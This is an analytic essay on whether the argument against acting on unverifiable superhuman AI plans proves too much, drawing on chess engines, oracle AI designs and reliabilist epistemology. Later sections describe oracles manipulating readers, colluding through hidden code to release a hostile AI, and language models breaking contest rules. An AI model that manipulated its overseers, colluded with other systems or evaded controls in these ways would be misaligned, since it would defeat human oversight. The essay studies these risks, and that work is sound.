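# Does the argument against unverifiable AI plans prove too much?

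## The argument about unverifiable plans and the charge against it

The unverifiable-plan argument in AI safety is that if people cannot tell whether a superhuman AI's plan is good, they are only trusting the AI when they approve it. Critics can object that people already act safely on machine outputs they cannot check.

In correspondence chess that allows computer help, a player might give up a rook because her chess engine suggests it, even though she can find no reason for the move. A government might ask a far more capable AI how to stop a pandemic, then carry out a plan of several thousand steps whose logic none of its experts can follow. Most people would think the player sensible and the government reckless, but she understands her move no better than the ministers understand their plan. If the government were reckless only because it didn't understand its plan, the player would be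 reckless too.

In what follows, the source is whatever system produced the output: a chess engine, a program that predicts protein structures, or a general planner.

### The premises

The best-known statement of the argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Points 28 to 30 are about checking an AGI's output and lead up to a claim about a "pivotal act", his term for a single very large step, taken with an AGI's help, that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he says he doesn't advocate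 it. MIRI's later edition uses "pivotal use" in the definition but doesn't change the substance of the three points.

The argument runs like this:

1. The source searches through options that people do not search, and people cannot work through all of them in their heads (point 28).
2. An output has its effects by way of the real world, which people only partly understand, so examining the output does not tell them whether the effects will be good (point 29).
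3. A plan that amounts to a pivotal act, and that people could not carry out already, depends on facts about the world that the source has and people lack (point 30).
4. So people cannot make such a plan safe by checking it first (point 30).
5. So anyone who approves the plan is trusting the source.

Yudkowsky doesn't state the last step of the argument in these three points, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does in his commentary, *On AGI Ruin*. He argues that if no output people can check is enough for a pivotal act, then performing one means trusting the AGI, and he sees no reason to expect that to be anything but a terrible idea.

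More careful reading wouldn't help, and an example later in the list shows why. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physics that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky also argues that if you can work out every effect of an AI's actions before it takes them, the AI is much weaker than humans in that domain. You couldn't do the same with a human as smart as yourself who was trying to fool you.

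Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published anonymous verdicts on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The claim that people cannot foresee all of an AI's options was among the most widely accepted. One member strongly agreed with the claim that the real world is opaque, and another mostly agreed but thought people might judge a plan by evaluating the reasoning behind it. The claim that no checkable output is powerful enough was among the most disputed. One of the two recorded objections was that verification is easier than generation, and the other was to the whole framing of pivotal acts.

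Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction within point 28. He grants that people can't examine every possibility the AI examines, but he doubts that this prevents them from seeing what the chosen output would do. He writes that people can often understand a course of action once someone proposes it, even if they had no hope of coming up with it themselves. He thinks the mathematician Terence Tao could probably read proofs by an AI far better at mathematics than he is and still catch it cheating on a step. He doesn't extend this to nanotechnology or protein folding.

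Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, gives the bluntest reply. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he calls the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's pivotal proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in research and development verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on its author's disagreements with Christiano, traces many of them to his belief that verifying solutions is generally easy. Christiano states most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without argument, and this one needs explaining. An engineer can verify that a new chip works by switching it on, but that isn't the kind of verification Yudkowsky rules out in points 28 to 30.

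### Inspection, trial and certificate

Checking by inspection means judging an output by examining it before anyone acts on it, as when the ministers read the plan or a grandmaster studies the move. Inspection can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

Checking by trial means using the output, or a sample of it, and observing the result. This requires no understanding of the output. A player who has no idea why an engine's moves work can still count how many games she wins. But she must be able to survive the failures and recognise them.

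A certificate is evidence that comes with an output and that a simple, trusted procedure can test. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not prime. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate because anyone can multiply them to check the answer, even if the method that found them is obscure. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, points out that testing a certificate can take far less effort than finding the solution. He distinguishes certificates from consistency checks, such as confirming that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs. Passing a consistency check is necessary but not sufficient, because a wrong answer can also pass. An AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, Cook writes, if you have a way to identify the other 10%.

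Points 28 to 30 are mainly about inspection, so Yudkowsky needs other points to rule out trial. In point 3 he argues that the first time an unaligned AI operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, it kills everyone, which leaves nobody to learn from the result. In point 11 he adds that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs. Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try, but he thinks people can learn something useful from experiments and failures before it.

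Certificates get less attention. Yudkowsky's conclusion that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable" covers them too. But his reason is that people lack the knowledge to trace a plan's results, and a certificate is meant to make that tracing unnecessary. He might answer that nobody can write down "the consequences are good" in a form that a simple procedure could test, but that would be a further premise that isn't among the three points.

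### A ban or a claim about evidence

People can take the unverifiable-plan argument in two ways, and the objection does very different damage to each.

The argument against unverifiable plans has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, people must not act on an output they cannot check. On the weak reading, if reviewers cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, their approval adds nothing to the trust the source already deserved. People may still act on the plan, but the case for doing so has to come from what they know about its source.

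Yudkowsky's text fits the weak reading better, because he doesn't ask for certainty about outcomes. Near the start of *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he wants "justifiable cause to believe" that such a system won't kill everyone. Nobody who held to the ban could accept those odds. He objects to the hope that checking can substitute for an AI that is safe to begin with.

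Still, his premises can easily lead someone to a ban. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. The essay claims that carrying it out would very probably kill all humans. If so, a plan can do exactly what its users asked for and still be lethal, and a plan no one can read starts with terrible odds of being safe. But no actual source draws plans at random. A chess engine picks the move it scores highest for winning, and a planner will also have a selection criterion, the quantity by which it chose this output over others. How bad the odds are depends on that criterion, and therefore on the plan's source.

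### What it means to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

The objection is quick to make, but one reader of the post commented that it reveals a flaw somewhere in an argument without showing where. Another pointed out that it always rests on an analogy, which may be a bad one. In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2013) writes that a critic who makes the charge might mean that a premise is false, that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are all true, or only that the premises don't conclusively support it. Mizrahi urges critics to decide which they mean.

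It matters whether an objection to the unverifiable-plan argument rejects a premise or denies that the conclusion follows. Christiano rejects a premise, since he thinks people can verify much more than Yudkowsky allows. Someone who brings up chess engines doesn't need to, because the player cannot see why the rook sacrifice works and is safe anyway. The most natural version of the charge against the ban is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because people who cannot check an output by looking at it may have other protection.

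A defender can answer the charge by naming a relevant difference between the cases. One commenter on the Slate Star Codex post did this for Bigfoot, arguing that people can test alleged hair samples and footprints but have no comparable test for a deity. A defender of the argument about plans would look for something chess has that the government's situation lacks, such as fixed rules and consequences confined to the game.

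The other answer is to accept the unwelcome conclusion. Gwern describes the general pattern in *One Man's Modus Ponens*. One person follows a valid argument to its conclusion, while another finds the conclusion unbelievable and rejects a premise. A defender of the ban who accepts the conclusion must say that the chess player should stop using her engine. On the weak reading, accepting it only means admitting that she is trusting the engine and that her own approval of the move adds nothing to that trust. This is not absurd, and her trust may be justified.

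### How far the ordinary cases fit

Besides chess engines, the usual examples are programs that predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, and programs that arrange the components of a computer chip. All three fit the claim that people cannot retrace what the source did. Nobody can go through the millions of positions an engine examines or the arrangements a layout program tries, and nobody can work out a large protein's shape in their head.

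The claim that the output depends on something people don't know also fits, though less evenly. Yudkowsky notes in his opening point that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go within about a day. But Manheim observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that people can watch AlphaZero's chess games and mostly follow what it is doing. The claim seems to fit proteins better, since protein folding is one of Mowshowitz's two examples of a field where people can't tell the consequences from the output.

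The three cases fit least well on the claim that outputs take effect through a world people only partly understand. A chess move takes effect in a game whose rules fill a few pages. Engineers can simulate and measure a chip layout before they manufacture anything. A predicted structure does concern biology, which people only partly understand, but it is a description and has no effect until a chemist decides to use it. So the three cases share enough with the government's plan to challenge a ban on acting without inspection, but it is much less clear whether they share enough to challenge the argument about pivotal acts.

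No one appears to have published a reply to point 30 that uses the phrase "proves too much". Critics who answer that point directly, including Christiano, dispute its premises or the idea of a pivotal act. Commenters on internet forums have made the charge by name, but against related claims. One used it against the view that delegating intellectual work you couldn't do yourself goes wrong by default, arguing that most white-collar jobs consist of delegated work. Another took an essay about an AI told to cure cancer and substituted other goals, starting with beating a grandmaster at chess, where the essay's reasoning plainly failed. The full objection has to be assembled from these remarks and a 2012 exchange about "tool AI" that only gives advice.

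## The case that the argument proves too much

The fullest material for the objection comes from a 2012 disagreement about whether an advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute, which later became MIRI. He complained that its researchers took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent, a system that acts on the world to achieve a goal. He thought a tool would be much safer.

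### Tool AI

Google Maps scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky describes tools and agents as both starting by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely results and some alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can build a system that only does the calculating.

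Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick its user. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but nothing in its instructions rewards deceiving anyone. He thought all the software he knew of could run this way, including the chess engine Rybka.

In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he described a procedure for checking plans before acting on them. The program prints a plan and answers questions about its effects. People examine the plan and change the program if the plan looks destructive. Once a plan looks safe, they carry it out by other means. After enough good results, they can automate more of the process.

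This combines inspection with trial, and Karnofsky seems to have given trial more weight. In the same post he imagines that the institute has designed an AI to be safe, with a formal argument that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people have checked. He still puts the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, also thought feedback was the main reason a tool would be safer. So Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI, would probably not have approved a pandemic plan of several thousand steps based on expert review alone.

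### Yudkowsky's examples, turned round

Yudkowsky answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that displaying a plan in a form people understand is one of the hard parts. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, tells you to move your pawn or lose. If you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Or suppose a planning AI gives you a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. You can't even confirm that the protein will fold into the shape the AI predicts. Yudkowsky describes these as answers "you'd have to take on faith".

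Requiring the AI to give only plans people can understand could still go wrong, as Yudkowsky shows with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. The forecast was accurate, the patient understood it, and his death ended the disease at no cost. If a source chooses its explanations for their effect on the reader, a clear explanation is no longer independent evidence that the plan is good.

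The objector can now use both of Yudkowsky's examples against a ban on unverifiable plans. Correspondence chess players routinely follow moves from engines much stronger than Deep Blue, and biologists plan experiments around predicted protein structures. Neither group seems wrong to do this.

Yudkowsky never drew that ban from his examples, though. He was explaining why a program can't easily justify itself to its user. Elsewhere in the reply, he even gives a reason to trust Deep Blue. Its programmers can't predict its moves, but they understand exactly what kind of work it does to find them. He contrasts Deep Blue with an AI that solves open problems in philosophy, where he doesn't see how anyone could know in advance that its method would reach the right answer.

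The protein example also supports the objection only in part. It contains two claims, that the protein will fold in a certain way and that it will cure cancer. Programs that predict structures address the first claim, but doctors would still need clinical trials to test the second. Yudkowsky also imagined a general planner as the source, whereas today's predicted structures come from specialised programs. The objector needs to show that this difference doesn't matter.

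### What a route planner could hide

One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply thought it made no sense to worry about hidden dangers in a tool like Google Maps, because A* search, a standard method for finding routes, has none. Yudkowsky says he would start with A* if he were designing Google Maps.

The method treats the map as a network of junctions, where each road has a cost, such as the minutes it takes to drive. For each junction *n* it reaches, the program calculates

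*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the length of the route from the start to that junction, and *h* estimates the remaining length to the destination. The program keeps extending whichever route has the lowest *f*. If *h* never overestimates, the first complete route the program selects is the shortest one.

This can be slow on a large map. Programmers can speed it up by multiplying *h* by a weight *w* greater than 1, which pushes the search towards the destination. The program may then miss the best route, but the route it returns takes at most *w* times as long as the best one. If *w* is 1.2 and the best route takes 50 minutes, the driver gets a route of 60 minutes or less.

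She can rely on that limit without comparing any routes herself, and the calculation can have no aim other than low cost. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* grants that Google Maps has a goal of sorts, to make the pixels on the screen show the shortest route, but says it is indifferent to everything else in the world.

However, the limit only covers costs on the map, which may include a bridge that closed yesterday. The commenter who defended A* recognised that the network might not match reality. They would use such tools to decide where products go on shelves but not to plan corporate strategy, and they wouldn't trust a black box that turned requests in English into plans.

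The objector can point to A* as a method people understand well enough to trust its output without checking it. But chess engines and structure predictors now rely partly on neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Understanding the general method gives much less assurance about what these systems will do, so to defend using them, the objector needs a reason for trust that doesn't depend on understanding the method.

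### Reliability as a ground for trust

Philosophers of science had met this problem in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether she should believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. Most scientific computing is essentially opaque to humans. If a computer performs a billion steps in a second, a person checking one step per second would need about 32 years to check them all.

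Slides titled *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quote a 2004 passage in which Humphreys concludes that computational science must stop insisting on transparency but leaves open what should replace it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a replacement. The sceptical argument they want to defeat looks a lot like the ban on unverifiable plans:

1. You are justified in believing a computed result only if you can survey the steps that led to it.
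2. Humans can't survey the steps of most scientific computations.
3. So humans aren't justified in believing most of the results.

Durán and Formanek accept the second claim and reject the first. They build on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but you have no such assurance if a bad machine made it by luck. You don't need to know how the machine works, and it doesn't have to be perfect.

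Goldman doesn't require you to have any evidence that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think science needs a stricter rule. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by scattering households at random. If the program's random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless, and the researcher may never notice. So anyone who relies on a method should be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* extends this duty to the public, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

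Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation:** Researchers confirm that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness:** Researchers build different models and see whether they agree.
- **History:** Researchers look at where the techniques have succeeded and failed before.
- **Expert judgement:** Specialists assess the assumptions and whether the results fall in a plausible range.

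For robustness, they describe a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated an epidemic of a flu-like illness in Italy with two models. One model represented individual Italians and their contacts in detail. The other divided the population into groups and tracked travel between them. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the less detailed one put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher. The agreement suggests that the timing doesn't come from a simplification in just one model. It can't rule out a mistake that both models share, such as an error in their starting conditions, which were identical.

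A government could ask for evidence of this kind before acting on a pandemic plan, even if no minister could follow the plan. That is a good answer to the ban, but it does little against the weak reading, because all four kinds of evidence are about the process that produced the result. Durán and Formanek themselves say that if people can't survey a simulation, its reliability has to come from procedures outside it.

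They also admit that they can't measure how much each kind of evidence contributes, or say where the chain of checks ends, since the procedures that show a simulation is reliable must themselves be reliable. They consider expert judgement weak on its own, but accept that climate scientists often have to rely on it more than on validation because data are scarce. A government facing a new pandemic would have a similar problem, since nobody could have compared the plan's results with those of earlier attempts.

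Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. This is close to the generality problem, the best-known difficulty for reliabilism. You can describe the process behind any belief in many ways, and its reliability depends on which description you choose. The AI that produced the pandemic plan was answering a question, but it was also planning an operation that nobody has attempted. It might have an excellent record of answering questions and no record of planning such operations. The choice of description matters much less for a chess engine, because its next game is so similar to its earlier ones.

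In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen raises a different problem. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. On a widely held view, this requires trust between people who can hold one another accountable. Opaque AI systems now do some of the same work, but nobody can hold a program accountable. Koskinen discusses Durán and Formanek's account but still concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory explanation of how scientists should depend on such systems.

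The objector can reply that a chess engine isn't accountable either, and the player does well by following it. But accountability gives people a reason to find and correct their errors. The player doesn't need her engine to be accountable because she finds out about its errors when she loses. Someone relying on a plan whose harms take years to appear doesn't find out so quickly, so Koskinen's criticism applies more strongly to such plans.

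### Medicines of unknown mechanism

The objector can cite medicine, where more is at stake than in a game. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) responds to critics who think doctors shouldn't rely on programs that can't justify their recommendations in terms of the causes at work in the body and the principles of medicine.

London replies that doctors often can't explain how their own treatments work. They prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody can fully explain why it works. Doctors also gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. If it were wrong to use a treatment without knowing its mechanism, doctors would have been wrong to prescribe either drug. London concludes that evidence of a treatment's results can matter more than an explanation of how it produces them, and researchers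 can collect the same sort of evidence about a diagnostic program.

Some ethicists argue that patients deserve an explanation from their doctor even when a program is reliable. That may be a good reason to limit such programs, but it concerns respect for patients, not whether it is safe to act on an unexplained recommendation.

London's argument is also a charge of proving too much, and it shows that high stakes alone can't distinguish the pandemic plan from ordinary cases. A dose of lithium only somewhat too high can poison a patient. Doctors know this because many people have taken the drug and doctors can measure its level in a patient's blood. They don't know why lithium works, but they know that it works and roughly what harm it can do, whereas the ministers know neither about their plan.

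Somebody had to take lithium before doctors knew any of this. The first patients took a real risk, but it was limited to a few people, and doctors could stop the treatment if it went badly. The analogy therefore supports trying a small part of an unexplained plan much more strongly than carrying out all of it at once.

### When a comparison is good enough

Yudkowsky argued that people might be unable to make sense of how an advanced AI represents the world. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't make sense of a printout of Google Maps' calculations either, but the program still makes good predictions and displays them in a way he understands. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict which films people would like, which blended 107 algorithms. He thought its predictions would be considerably harder to explain than Google Maps'. Karnofsky guessed that the people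 who built it had found good ways to see what it was doing.

Yudkowsky worried that the discussion was a game of what he calls "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a group of past cases that suits it and insists that the new case will turn out the same way, even if the new case differs more from the old ones than they differ from each other. Another commenter complained that this objection was itself a way to win the game, since it let Yudkowsky set aside evidence from every similar case.

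How similar the cases need to be depends on what the objector wants to show. The ban covers every output people can't check, so one safe exception, such as the chess player, refutes it. To show that the government may carry out its plan, the objector needs ordinary uses that are safe for reasons that also apply to the plan. It isn't enough that people can't follow the reasoning in either case.

The defender has to find a difference that matters to the argument, because any two cases differ somehow. In chess, one such difference is that a bad move usually loses only a game, so the player can survive the engine's mistakes and learn from them. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* thought driving directions were probably fine, but not "big and complicated plans for something important" that people follow without understanding. That may be right, but the defender still has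 to explain why size and complexity should change the verdict.

A discussion under Yudkowsky's reply suggests looking for such explanations by starting with a clearly safe AI and adding complications until its safety is no longer clear. The example is a program that uses labour statistics to give schoolchildren career advice. If one child follows its advice and becomes a doctor, she has no noticeable effect on the demand for doctors. If every child uses the program and it sends too many of them into medicine, doctors become less valuable and the advice turns out to be bad. The program may work exactly as before, but its success with individual children was never evidence about what would happen if they all followed its advice.

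## The reply that narrow domains and fixed objectives make the difference

A defender of the unverifiable-plan argument can say that the chess player is safe because her engine does only one thing, in a game with fixed rules. Someone gave roughly this answer to the commenter who had replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". They wrote that a chess program works only with board positions, and its programmers can state exactly what counts as winning. A general AI that knows about the outside world would have vastly more ways to win the same game, and nobody could easily tell it which were acceptable.

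### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- The possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search through all the best ones.
- What people know about how the domain works doesn't let them easily rule out a given event, or rule out that someone could reach a given goal.

Yudkowsky sketches a spectrum that runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the Internet to the real world. In *Logical game*, he asks the reader to imagine that the universe has shrunk to a chessboard and two players, and that the rules of chess are unbreakable laws of physics. In a real room, a player could also bribe her opponent, drug him, or move the pieces while he isn't looking. Real-world tic-tac-toe is further along the spectrum than logical Go because it allows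 this kind of interference, even though tic-tac-toe is the simpler game.

Logical chess meets the condition about search, since nobody can examine all the good strategies, but it fails the condition about ruling things out, because legal moves can only change the board. That makes it a narrow domain, meaning one whose rules people know and whose possible consequences they can bound.

The correspondence player has a real opponent who might take a bribe, but her engine searches only the logical game, so it will never suggest one. If she used a system that had information about her opponent and looked for any way to win, the same game would become a rich domain. Whether a domain is narrow therefore depends on both the task and what the source takes into account.

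The commenter who brought up chess accepted that some tasks are more entangled with the world than others, but asked why danger should begin at one level of difficulty and entanglement and not at a level twice or ten times as high. Yudkowsky's spectrum doesn't settle this, since it orders domains without marking where the safe ones end.

### Predicting an answer and recognising one

If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as it does. So anyone who uses an engine much stronger than they are has to accept surprises. *Cognitive uncontainability*, from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, distinguishes this from a worse situation, in which the AI knows facts that people don't and people can't recognise its solution even when they see it.

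The example is again an air conditioner, shown this time to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of the machine. *Strong uncontainability* gives a tenth-century version and explains that the observer doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

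The rook sacrifice falls between these cases. The player can't recognise it as a good move, but she knows every rule that makes it one, and with enough time she could work through the continuations. More time wouldn't help the man with the sketch. When they have to decide, neither person's approval is much evidence that the choice is good. But the player knows the move can only lead to another chess position, while the man can't put any such limit on what the machine might do.

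If he had a working air conditioner and something to power it, he could switch it on and feel the cold air within minutes. But in Arbital's version, nobody runs the machine or explains it. That condition suits a plan that can't be tested before it is carried out, but it rules out the check anyone would actually use on an air conditioner.

Still, people learn from a trial only what they think to look for. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports a test of a one-hose air conditioner, which blows indoor air out of the window and so draws in warm air from elsewhere. The experimenter predicted that a second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%, and Christiano predicted 33 to 43%. The increase was smaller than either predicted, at 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

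But the room had stayed fairly cool even with the air conditioner off. Compared with the temperature then, one hose on the high setting cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F. The experimenter concluded that most buyers don't notice they are getting half the cooling they could have, and that repeated trials likewise won't fix AI problems that nobody notices. The experimenter hadn't planned this second comparison and told readers to be suspicious of it. Critics replied that the one-hose machine had made the room comfortable, which was all most buyers wanted.

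Both sides agree that the machine cooled the room, so the rejoinder is strong for someone who only wants a cool room. It is much weaker as evidence that the machine does no harm elsewhere. For decades many air conditioners contained chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and nobody could have discovered that by switching one on.

These comparisons suggest three features that could make an output safer when nobody can check it by inspection: the selection criterion doesn't depend on the output's effect on its reader, people know the rules of the domain, and the output can carry only a limited range of messages.

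### When the selection criterion ignores the reader

A commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 essay wrote that Google Maps "does not manipulate you, because it does not see you". A search selects outputs that score well on its criterion. If the criterion doesn't measure the reader's reaction, the output can mislead her only by accident, so it will rarely be an elaborate deception.

A criterion that looks harmless can still make an AI's output depend on how readers will react to it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a trusted oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted either way. Both predictions would be accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one it gives. An oracle that chose its answers to make the world more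 predictable could be very dangerous, because a world without people might be the easiest to predict.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. Occasionally, at random, the users never see the answer. An automated system waits to find out what happens and scores the answer. In every other case the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

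*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores the answer *o* against the true value *F*. If *S* penalises the square of the error, the best answer is the average value of *F* in cases where nobody reads the prediction. The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because it earns a reward only when it has none.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company earned its normal profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, if the network publishes a prediction of 6 for a company that would normally earn 6, the company earns 7.8. The only published prediction that would come true is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not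 for public ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions.

Hiding real answers is also slow and expensive. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides the answers only in the model of the world the system plans with. Neither version removes the influence of other oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own prediction, but takes into account that people will read the other oracle's. Together they can arrive at the same self-fulfilling forecast that a single ordinary oracle might give.

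It is also hard to know whether training has produced an oracle that ignores its influence, because past records contain no cases in which the new oracle's predictions changed the outcome. An oracle that would exploit its influence can therefore do as well on those records as one that would ignore it. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions would be ideal, but they don't expect one to arise by default and don't know how to train for it.

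A commenter on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* was more optimistic. They were answering the claim that an AI trained only on mathematics could still acquire goals about the wider world, and they thought this was possible, but only with some very particular mathematics. They argued that a fusion reactor design affects the world if someone builds the reactor, but that training which never rewards designs for those effects won't tend to select designs that steer the world in any particular direction.

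In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prove that this optimism is justified. They propose a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people use it. The data also separate "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the predictor treats people's goals as facts to explain instead of adopting them.

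Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor would be dangerous in their sense only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They also argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in training favours them. If both assumptions hold, training probably won't produce one. But they specify what the data processing must achieve without supplying a finished method, and their result doesn't cover honest mistakes. An honest predictor can miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it.

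A pandemic planner can't ignore people in this way, because its plan works only if officials carry it out and the public cooperates. But a planner that takes people's reactions into account can also work out what would persuade a minister to approve a plan.

### When people know the rules

Known rules let people work out the most damage an output could do before they see it. The player can say at the start of a game that the worst any legal move can do is lose it for her, even if she never understands the move.

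Parts of the real world have similar limits. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, which people understand well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive chemicals. But people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although they were biologically the same. It would be surprising if our generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. Even if our physics is complete, human psychology has many pathways that nobody understands, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it.

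Rules also limit only what they describe. A chemist who is sure that a flask won't produce gold may be much less sure that it won't produce a poisonous gas. A government can rely on every law of chemistry in its pandemic plan and still not know whether the plan will cause a panic.

The source also may not be confined to the rules people have in mind. A perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, but the computer running it is part of the physical world. An automated search once produced a circuit that exploited physics its designers hadn't modelled, and language models told to win at chess have sometimes broken the rules of the contest. In both cases people knew the rules of the task, but other rules also governed what the system could do.

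### When the output can carry few messages

A chess position usually allows a few dozen legal moves, so a recommended move carries about five bits of information. That is as much as five yes-or-no answers, which is too little to contain a persuasive speech.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", relies on this. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle gets its highest reward by escaping and that some message would persuade people to release it. The users restrict it to a list of answers they are confident doesn't include such a message. The users might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

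Safe answers can become unsafe when combined. Suppose users trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't score the first half until they have seen the second, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into small parts and verify one part at a time.

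*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* makes a more drastic objection to both of their designs. Many low-bandwidth oracles might each contribute a fragment of code for a hostile AI that would reward them all once it took over. Two counterfactual oracles would be enough if each hid in its answer a design for an AI that would reward the other. They wouldn't have to communicate, since each might work out that the other was reasoning the same way. Whether real oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions and on the precautions people take. A commenter suggested that each oracle should predict a world in which every program that reasons as it does returns a blank, but admitted this might be hard to specify.

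A single chess engine also sends a message with each move, for a total of about 200 bits over a forty-move game, which is enough for a short sentence. So the player is safe mainly because the engine has nothing to communicate to her, rather than because the messages are small.

Even a short answer can be harmful. If a government has promised to follow the oracle's advice on whether to close its borders, a one-bit answer decides whether they close. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where an unlikely outcome becomes likely just because the oracle names it. They also suggest a way to handle answers that are hard to judge. If an oracle picks a research project from a list, the users can fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. This tests the oracle's choice, but it works only where people can try both options.

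### Safe but useless

In a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob, Alice proposes the most extreme form of these restrictions, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it is safe only if its builders have succeeded in giving it the goal of doing nothing else. He adds that it would be less useful than an AI that acts, unless someone asked it how to build such an AI, in which case it would be no safer.

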